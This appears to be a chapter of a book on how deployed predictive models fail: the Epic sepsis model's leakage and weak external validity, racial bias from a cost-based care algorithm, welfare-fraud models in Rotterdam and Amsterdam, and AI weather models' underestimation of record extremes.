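Epic Systems sells software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released a model that uses those records to give each patient a sepsis score, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Epic had developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

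In June 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on their own hospital's records. The test covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

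At these rates, about 70 of every 1,000 stays involve sepsis, and the model catches 33% of them, or about 23. It raises alerts in 180 stays altogether, so about one in eight stays with an alert involves sepsis, which is close to the 12% that the researchers reported.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It added that a higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of the sepsis cases. The AUROC would have stayed the same because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

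Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic also said the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The critics had used the same patients as evidence against the model, because they were only 7% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. The model raised alerts in about 6,900 stays, so staff would have had to respond to roughly 38 alerts to find each of these patients. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long each check takes and how much patients benefit from earlier treatment.

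### Alerts that follow the doctor's suspicion

Hospital records don't show exactly when a patient became septic. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from hospital bills and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A bill for sepsis is a proxy label, a recorded quantity used as the training target in place of what the developers actually want to predict. Another hospital algorithm similarly used cost in place of illness. Singh objected that the model therefore learned to predict the cases clinicians noticed, at the time they noticed them, even though they miss some.

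The model also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at ten o'clock and orders antibiotics. The model recalculates its scores every 15 minutes, so by a quarter past ten the order can raise the patient's score and trigger an alert. If the hospital later bills for sepsis, the prediction counts as correct, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis before the alert. Antibiotic orders predict sepsis well in old records, but they don't yet exist when a warning would be most useful. The suspected shortcut is therefore very similar to data leakage.

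Kamran and colleagues tested for the problem in 2024 by discarding predictions made after treatment had begun. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first model's AUROC then fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. But the method itself can cause part of such a fall. Researchers often judge each stay by its highest score. If they cut off septic patients' records at the start of treatment but keep the whole stay for other patients, the septic patients have fewer chances to reach a high score.

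Data from two county emergency departments in Houston also suggest that the alerts came late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits from 2023. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half got the alert only after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Only 7.6% of alerts came in the six hours before sepsis. Another 3,180 patients had sepsis without any alert.

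Three findings together suggest that the model took a shortcut by copying doctors: it used antibiotics as an input, Epic set the time of onset by clinicians' actions, and the model did worse once researchers removed predictions made after treatment. Late alerts alone don't prove this, since a patient's temperature and blood results may also become abnormal late. Changing only the antibiotic input and measuring how the score responds would give much more direct evidence, but as far as these studies show, nobody outside Epic has published such a test.

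### The same model in different hospitals

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first model gave AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Some of this variation comes from how researchers ran the tests, and some from differences between patients. A study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals found that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once (University of Michigan IHPI, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

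A model's accuracy can vary in this way even if the model doesn't rely on a shortcut. Most people in an emergency department are clearly not septic, so the sickest are easy to rank above them. In intensive care, nearly everyone has abnormal blood results or a failing organ, so septic patients are harder to pick out. Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's second version on predictions for the next eight hours, using the same model and the same definition of sepsis in every setting. Its AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

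### The second version

Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can also adjust it to their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. They set each system's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

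| Health system | Sepsis beginning in the emergency department | AUROC | Threshold, out of 100 | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 38.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 44.2% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 71.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 60.3% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version ran in the background on the same patients, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. The second version was better in every system, but local adjustment had not removed the differences between hospitals. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

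These figures leave out some of the hardest cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and excluded patients who became septic in that hour. This removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases in Michigan. Doctors there would have had no reliable score for those patients before the sepsis began.

The rise from 0.63 in 2021 to 0.92 at MetroHealth also overstates the improvement, because the 2021 test covered hospitalized patients and the 2026 test included people who came only to the emergency department. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. The second version's AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The comparison of the two versions on the same patients is a better measure of progress.

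The second version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicion. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, a body culture or lactate (a blood test ordered when doctors fear sepsis), AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no drop for the most widely used research definition when they kept only predictions made before antibiotic or culture orders. But AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate order.

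Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not drop significantly before doctors recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same time. AUPRC tends to rise when a larger share of the patients have the disease, so the restriction probably changed which patients were in the comparison. The second version's inputs still include medications and procedures, some of which may reflect what doctors suspect.

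Epic changed the target, the inputs, the fitting method and the local training in one release, so the study by Wong and colleagues can't show which change helped. Still, accuracy improved after Epic replaced a fairly simple formula with one that is harder to read.

### What counts as sepsis

Dutta and colleagues also tested how much the result depends on the definition. They applied three common definitions to the same 198,494 encounters, using the same model's scores each time.

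| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Changing the definition moved the AUROC by up to 0.09. The first version's score in Michigan was 0.13 to 0.20 below Epic's own figures, so a difference in definition could explain much of that gap, though probably not all of it. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that its billing-based definition was imprecise and not what hospitals and patients care about.

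Two of the three definitions also depend on what doctors do. Sepsis-3, as researchers usually apply it to records, requires a culture order and antibiotics. If nobody notices or treats a patient's sepsis, the patient counts as not having it, and a correct alert counts as a false alarm. An alert may also persuade a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that make a patient meet the definition, so a false alarm can count as correct. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by hiding the scores from staff. Wong and colleagues couldn't, but the recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new version replaced the old one.

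### Reviews, and a model that travelled well

A 2026 meta-analysis combined 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below Epic's uncertainty range. The tools for predicting readmission and end-of-life care needs also fell below Epic's ranges. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models and that it already advises hospitals to test and adjust the models locally. The reply is fair regarding the second version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the first in August 2025.

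Sepsis prediction overall looks much better in the research literature. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a review by Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), found a combined AUROC of 0.913 across 34 studies. But the reviewers estimated that a comparable model in a new setting could have an AUROC anywhere from 0.660 to 0.983. The first Epic model's AUROC ended up near the bottom of that range.

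Most of the 34 studies were retrospective, a weakness they share with the COVID-19 models, and many used the same few public data sets. Their average result is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will work in a hospital about to install one. At least one of the reviewers works for the company AITRICS.

Duke University's Sepsis Watch is evidence that a learned model can keep its accuracy in a new place. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 emergency department encounters at Summa Health, a community health system with different patients from Duke's. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites, much better than the first Epic model achieved in most outside tests.

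The results aren't directly comparable with Epic's, though. The Summa test used records from 2020 and 2021 and covered only emergency departments, where ranking patients is easier. Researchers from Duke, where the model was developed, also took part. Precision was still low, with an AUPRC of 0.177 to 0.252, similar to the 0.24 that Dutta and colleagues found for Epic's second version. Because sepsis is rare, even a model that ranks patients very well can produce mostly false alarms.

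### Whether the alerts help patients

An alert can be useful even if the model's AUROC is disappointing, if it leads staff to act sooner. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared care before and after two children's emergency departments introduced the model. It scored lower than the vendor had reported, but children with sepsis received their first fluids 16.7 minutes sooner on average after its introduction, and antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner. The change in antibiotic timing was of borderline statistical significance.

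Deaths among these children fell from 6% to 4%, which could be chance. The alert also prompted nurses to call a team meeting about the child, so the meeting may have contributed as much as the model. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study of the first version of Epic's model in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44%. That study identified cases from billing codes, so if the alerts led staff to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen even without better treatment.

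Readable rules also have problems. The oldest common sepsis rule, SIRS, counts how many of four signs are abnormal: temperature, heart rate, breathing and white blood cells. TechTarget reports a study in five hospitals that compared the first version of Epic's model with SIRS and two other simple scores. At higher thresholds, Epic's model was more accurate overall, but it was slower and missed more cases. A nurse can calculate SIRS at the bedside and see why it raised an alarm, but many illnesses other than sepsis cause the same signs.

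### Formulas that outsiders could not read

Google Flu Trends and the first Epic model were both simple. Google Flu Trends had 45 search terms and a single fitted coefficient, and the Epic model was a regression of a kind that doctors have used for decades. Their owners could have published them in a readable form but did not. As with COMPAS, the models were opaque because of a business decision rather than because they used machine learning.

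Publishing the models would probably have exposed some of their faults. A doctor who saw that the sepsis score gave a large weight to antibiotic orders might have realised that it partly measured a colleague's suspicion of sepsis, as Rudin would expect. Researchers with Google's 45 search terms could have checked which ones people searched for more often after each change to the search engine. Lazer and colleagues complained that even the few example terms Google released seemed unrelated to the system's estimates.

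Secrecy can't fully explain these failures. Anyone could compare Google's weekly estimates with the CDC's, yet the overestimates that began in August 2011 only became widely known in February 2013. Epic said in 2021 that its customers had "complete transparency" into the sepsis model. If that was true, many hospitals used the model despite having access to its formula; otherwise, they bought a medical warning system they couldn't examine. Either way, Michigan could not have worked out the model's AUROC for its own patients from the weights alone, because AUROC also depends on how sick the patients are and how doctors record sepsis.

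## Deployed systems that reproduced bias: health care and welfare

Epic's first sepsis model was trained using hospital bills as a proxy label for sepsis, and bills reflect what clinicians noticed as well as how sick patients were. Errors in a proxy label make a model less accurate, and if they mostly affect one group, they also bias the model against that group, even though nobody wrote a rule to do so.

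Records of past decisions have a similar effect, since a model trained to imitate caseworkers will learn their prejudices along with their skill. Uneven sampling can produce a bias even when every record is correct. Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women on welfare have broken a rule. Investigators check men at random but check women only after a tip, and half of the tips are right. The records will show violations by 20% of the men checked and 50% of the women checked. A model fitted to these records will rate women as riskier, and testing it on held-out records won't reveal the error because they were sampled the same way.

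Removing sex from the data may not prevent bias, because other features can stand in for it. The usual example is Amazon's hiring tool, which Dastin (2018) described in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on interviews with five people familiar with the project. From 2014, Amazon's engineers built 500 models to find patterns in ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed". Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it had found, but could not be sure it had found them all.

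Amazon's recruiting tool is a weak example of harm from a deployed system. It was experimental, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company says its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but Dastin's sources say recruiters looked at its recommendations and never relied on them alone. The models also often recommended unqualified people, so bias was only one reason Amazon abandoned the tool.

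Leaving out a protected trait can make a bias worse. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* studied a risk score that used family history, which was less complete in the records of Black participants. Without race as an input, the score underestimated their risk. Adding race increased the proportion of Black participants in the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%.

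### Ranking patients by cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

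The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims data, including diagnoses, drugs, costs, age and sex but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. They asked whether a given score *R* meant the same thing for both groups:

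E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white]

E stands for the average, and *Y* is a patient outcome in the following year. The two sides were nearly equal when *Y* was cost. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But the two sides differed when *Y* was illness. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

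The algorithm predicted cost well for both Black and white patients, and the error was in choosing cost as the target. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues mention other obstacles to getting care, including transport, work, child care, and distrust between patients and doctors. A model that predicts these costs accurately has to underestimate how sick Black patients are. Testing it on held-out data would not reveal the problem, because the test would also treat cost as the right answer.

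Comparing average scores would also have been misleading, because it might have suggested a small advantage for Black patients. Their scores averaged the 52nd percentile, compared with the 50th for white patients, but they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2.

The researchers simulated a fairer selection to measure how many sicker patients the algorithm had passed over. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance, so a better algorithm would probably raise the share by less.

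The researchers got a more realistic estimate by training three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
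| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was the best at predicting what its own label measured, but the other two did nearly as well, so a developer comparing only predictive accuracy could reasonably have chosen any of the three. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than white patients despite being sicker, so the records may have missed more of their illnesses. The choice of inputs also matters when the label is biased. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this problem for this case. For example, distance from a clinic could help a model predict low spending without indicating good health. Adding it as an input might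 improve the cost prediction but worsen the ranking by need.

### What happened to the cost algorithms

Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested keeping the inputs and the training method but replacing the label with an index that combined predicted health and cost. The change reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The researchers began working unpaid with the manufacturer on a version for future release.

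The paper did not name the product, but New York's regulators identified it as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro in a letter to the company on 25 October 2019, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that they wanted the company to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study's claims. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* describes a later memo in which one of the two state departments behind the letter told insurers to test AI for bias in underwriting and pricing. Those rules do not cover decisions about who gets a place in a care programme.

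Hospitals still use predictive models to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up care. *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2025) reports a survey in which 79% of hospitals with predictive models used them this way. The hospitals were less likely to evaluate these models than the ones they used in clinical care.

The case weakens the view that readable assumptions protect people. People in the industry knew about the assumption that cost can stand in for need, and the Society of Actuaries had ranked the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. Experts could have objected without seeing the algorithms' weights, but most apparently thought cost was a sensible target, partly because the programmes were also meant to save money.

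### Rotterdam's list of suspects

From 2017, Rotterdam used a machine learning system to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The city built it with help from the consultancy Accenture and retrained it every year. In 2023, the investigative journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published a reconstruction of the last version. Rotterdam had given them the code and the trained model but refused to release the training data, much of which it then disclosed by accident in the source code of a file of charts.

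The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, some 20 facts about language, and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It was a set of gradient-boosted trees, like the second Epic model. A person can follow a single tree of up to nine questions, but the score combined the results of 500 trees. The city referred the people with the highest scores for investigation, an average of 1,000 a year. Some had to send in documents. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly looked through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

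The label recorded whether an earlier investigation had found a violation, deliberate or not. Some investigations selected people at random, but others followed anonymous tips or targeted particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the training data had a violation, compared with about 21% of those selected at random.

The data also contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age was by far the most important input, and younger people got higher scores. With so few examples, the model's scores for the youngest recipients were probably unreliable.

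Lighthouse Reports tested the effect of a single feature by making two copies of the training data, setting everyone to "man" in one and "woman" in the other, and scoring both. People were 1.25 times as likely to exceed the high-risk threshold when listed as women as when listed as men. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to exceed it as the same people with good Dutch. When the journalists changed several features at once to describe a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they described a single Dutch man.

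Changing one feature at a time can separate its effect from the effects of related features. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7, but when the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other features that parents tend to share, such as a past relationship, and would have remained if the question about children had been removed.

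These tests show that the model rated some groups as higher risk, but not that it was wrong about them more often. Lighthouse Reports did not have the fraud labels, so it could not compare error rates. Some groups may have broken the rules more often, but the city's records would not be a reliable way to check because of how it chose people to investigate.

The model also wasn't very accurate. According to the city's own documents, it was 50% more accurate than random selection. If that refers to the share of investigations that found a violation, the share would rise from 21% to about 32%, and about two out of three people investigated would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve, called it "essentially random guessing", which seems slightly too harsh if the 50% figure is right.

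Rotterdam's programmers had written a script to check whether the model over-selected people by gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city never used it. The city says it changed the inputs four times and suspended the model in 2021, after other internal assessments found bias the city could not remove. The WIRED article, republished by the Pulitzer Center, also credits outside auditors, who had warned that some of the data could produce biased results and that citizens couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. Some later accounts wrongly say that the system ended in 2023 and that the journalists caused it to end.

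*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, argues that people could have identified the biases in advance by examining the input categories. This is convincing for language, since Rotterdam's Court of Audit had already identified fluency in Dutch as a possible source of discrimination. But a list of inputs doesn't show whether each one raises or lowers the score, or by how much, so the journalists needed the trained model to find out.

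### Amsterdam tries to do it properly

Amsterdam set out to avoid these mistakes. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which new welfare applications needed investigation. Caseworkers had been making that choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports published a separate technical analysis.

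The city chose an explainable boosting machine, the same kind of model that Caruana and colleagues had used for pneumonia. Smart Check had only 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The designers left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. They also consulted a council of welfare recipients and advocates, whose objections led the city to drop age and reduce the number of inputs. The council still wanted the project stopped, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

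The city trained the system on 3,400 past investigations, so the labels depended on the judgement of its own staff. It admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. It then had to decide what a fair result would be, and the figures for the first version show how much that choice matters.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
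| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the last. This is possible because the share of applications labelled as worth investigating differed between the groups, at about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants (calculated from the table). Even a model that made no mistakes would therefore flag a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants. If a model flagged 60% of the applications labelled as worth investigating and 30% of the others in both groups, its error rates would be identical for the two groups, but 36% of its flags would be wrong for Dutch applicants and 25% for non-Dutch applicants. When the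 underlying rates differ, closing the gap on one measure generally leaves or widens a gap on another.

Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. By that measure, the first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

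The developers corrected for nationality by reweighting the training data. Among applications labelled as worth investigating, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. They did the reverse for the other applications. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, and the difference in wrongful flags nearly disappeared. However, Lighthouse Reports found that the correction widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. In internal tests, the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

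### What the pilot measured

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The model flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding those that needed investigation. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. In late November, the city official in charge ended the project, which had cost about €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

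The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so it greatly overestimated how common problems were. Raising the threshold would have fixed this. Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed, but some of the difference could be chance. Suppose half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 of 800, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The applicants in the pilot may also have differed from those in the earlier tests.

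No one could predict this result from Smart Check's readable design, because the bias depended on who applied and on which applications were actually worth investigating, and the model's curves show neither. Openness did allow welfare recipients to object to particular inputs before the city used them, and journalists to check the city's figures. Amsterdam also found the problem after a few months, while Rotterdam had used its model for about four years.

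### Compared with caseworkers, doctors and scorecards

When Amsterdam ended the pilot, it went back to having caseworkers screen applications. The city had also tested the caseworkers' decisions for bias, which is rare, and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The corrected model had wrongly flagged the same groups in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision to accept bias. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center.

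It is hard to say whether the model or the caseworkers were more biased. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced caseworkers during the pilot, so there were no human decisions on the same applications to compare. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but even if that happened, the published results don't include a comparison of bias on the same applications.

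Obermeyer and colleagues had better data for a comparison with doctors, who made the final decisions about enrolment in the care programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have made it 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have made it 26.9%. So the doctors corrected little of the algorithm's bias, if any. But they were working from its scores, so the comparison can't show whom they would have chosen without it.

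Written rules can contain the same biases. Several Dutch cities used a fraud scorecard, introduced more than 20 years ago, that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. The national authorities phased it out in 2020, but Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that some municipalities kept using software with the same scoring method. The journalists had to obtain the scorecard through freedom of information requests, so affected people could not easily have read it. In medicine, a standard formula for kidney function explicitly included a race adjustment that could restrict Black patients' access to transplants, as *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* notes.

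People can measure a model's bias more precisely than a person's. The journalists could score every person in Rotterdam's training data once as a man and once as a woman, but a caseworker asked to judge the same file twice would remember the first time. Researchers can send matched files to many caseworkers, but this mostly reveals an average, not what one caseworker would have done with one applicant. A model is also easier to change. Replacing a label removed 84% of the measured bias in the cost algorithm, and a training course seems unlikely to do that for thousands of doctors.

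Amsterdam's experience suggests that such a correction may not hold everywhere, especially when the labels themselves are in doubt. Outsiders also can't measure anything without access to the system. Lighthouse Reports contacted dozens of cities, and at first only Rotterdam provided its trained model and code, after nearly two years of requests and negotiations. Amsterdam complied much faster when the journalists asked about Smart Check in 2023. Rotterdam's model ranked every welfare recipient in the city, so any bias in it could affect far more people than a single prejudiced caseworker could.

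## Learned and physics-based methods compared on the same task

Weather forecasters can compare physics-based and learned systems every day. Both forecast the same weather from nearly the same starting point, and within days anyone can check which was closer. Amsterdam never published a comparison of its welfare model and its caseworkers on the same applications. The explicit models in weather forecasting are also unusually good. Their equations come from a well-tested theory of how air moves, unlike the formulas Breiman complained about, which statisticians had picked for convenience.

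### How the two kinds of forecast work

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each one. Equations for motion, heat and mass give the rate at which each quantity is changing, and the computer multiplies this rate by a short time step to get the next state. If wind were the only thing that changed the temperature *T* of a box, the step would be

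*T*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *T*(*t*) − *u* (Δ*T*/Δ*x*) Δ*t*

where *u* is the wind speed and Δ*T*/Δ*x* is how much warmer the air gets per metre in the direction of the wind. Suppose a wind of 10 m/s blows from a region where the air gets 1°C colder every 100 km. The box then cools by 0.06°C in ten minutes, and 144 such steps make a one-day forecast. Clouds and gusts are often smaller than a box, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas whose constants they fit to measurements, as engineers do with the friction coefficient μ.

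A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network, which its developers fit to decades of past weather. The network takes the present state of the atmosphere and outputs the state some hours later, often six or twelve. To forecast further ahead, the model takes its own output as the next input. ETV Bharat's *How Google DeepMind's Open-Source WeatherNext AI Gives Forecasters An Extra Day* (2026) reports that one such model produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip, whereas a physics-based forecast needs a supercomputer.

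The past weather usually comes from ERA5, a reanalysis data set from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). To make it, the centre ran a physics-based model over past decades and kept correcting it with observations from the time. ERA5 therefore has a value for every point on a grid, including places without instruments. Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) points out in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that physics-based models built the baseline that the learned models trained on. Learned forecasts therefore depend on the physical equations too, and can inherit their errors. For example, ERA5's winds in tropical cyclones are too weak.

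### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) report the clearest result in favour of physics-based methods in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They compared HRES, ECMWF's main physics-based model, with three learned models: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and Fuxi from a team in Shanghai.

A value counted as a record if it was more extreme than any in ERA5 for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the years that most of the networks had trained on. In 2020, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land outside Antarctica. Heat records were about five times as common as cold ones, as expected in a warming climate, and the warming is itself a distribution shift.

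Record-breaking weather is so rare that it hardly affects an ordinary benchmark. Across 244,450 land cells and two times of day, even heat records made up only about one in 1,100 cases in 2020. The models ranked differently on records alone.

| Forecast | All cases in 2020 | Records only |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | GraphCast and Fuxi better than HRES at most lead times | HRES better than all three at almost all lead times |
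| Wind | All three learned models better than HRES at nearly all lead times | HRES better than all three at almost all lead times |

HRES's advantage on records was largest at short lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it predicts) and shrank after about five days. The same pattern held for 2018 and for versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather run as they would be in daily forecasting.

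The learned models forecast heat records too cool and cold records too warm, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the networks have a soft cap near the most extreme local value in their training data. A network with a hard cap at the old heat record would underestimate a new one by the full margin, so it would be 3°C too low when the record was broken by 3°C. The straight line through the braking measurements failed similarly at 40 m/s. HRES slightly underestimated the largest heat and wind records, but its error for cold records stayed nearly constant.

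The learned models also predicted too few records, and they tended to miss the same ones. Zhang and colleagues think this may come from the models' shared training data. If so, agreement between two learned models is weaker evidence for a forecast's accuracy than it seems.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasts only on days when something extreme happened can reward exaggeration. Suppose that on certain days the temperature is equally likely to reach 40°C or 30°C, and nobody can tell in advance which. A forecaster who always says 40°C will be right on every day that reaches 40°C, so this is the best strategy if only those days count, though it is useless to the public. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma, and it could have favoured HRES if HRES forecast extremes too often.

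Zhang and colleagues checked for this in several ways. Over all cases, none of the models had errors large enough to suggest systematic exaggeration. HRES still did better when the researchers counted false alarms as well as missed records. For the same share of records caught, a larger share of its warnings were right. HRES was also more accurate in the cases where both it and a version of GraphCast had predicted a record. Choosing cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids the dilemma completely, but this test covers far fewer cases and leaves out every record that GraphCast failed to predict.

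A different objection is that the three networks learned by minimising squared error. This could explain why they predicted too few records, but it can't easily explain why HRES had both less bias and smaller errors when records occurred. Minimising squared error favours a forecast in the middle of the possible outcomes. In the example, such a network would forecast 35°C and be five degrees too low on every day that reached 40°C. A realistic simulation would forecast 40°C on half of those days and 30°C on the other half, so it would also be five degrees too low on average, and its typical error (the root mean square) would be larger, at 7.1°C.

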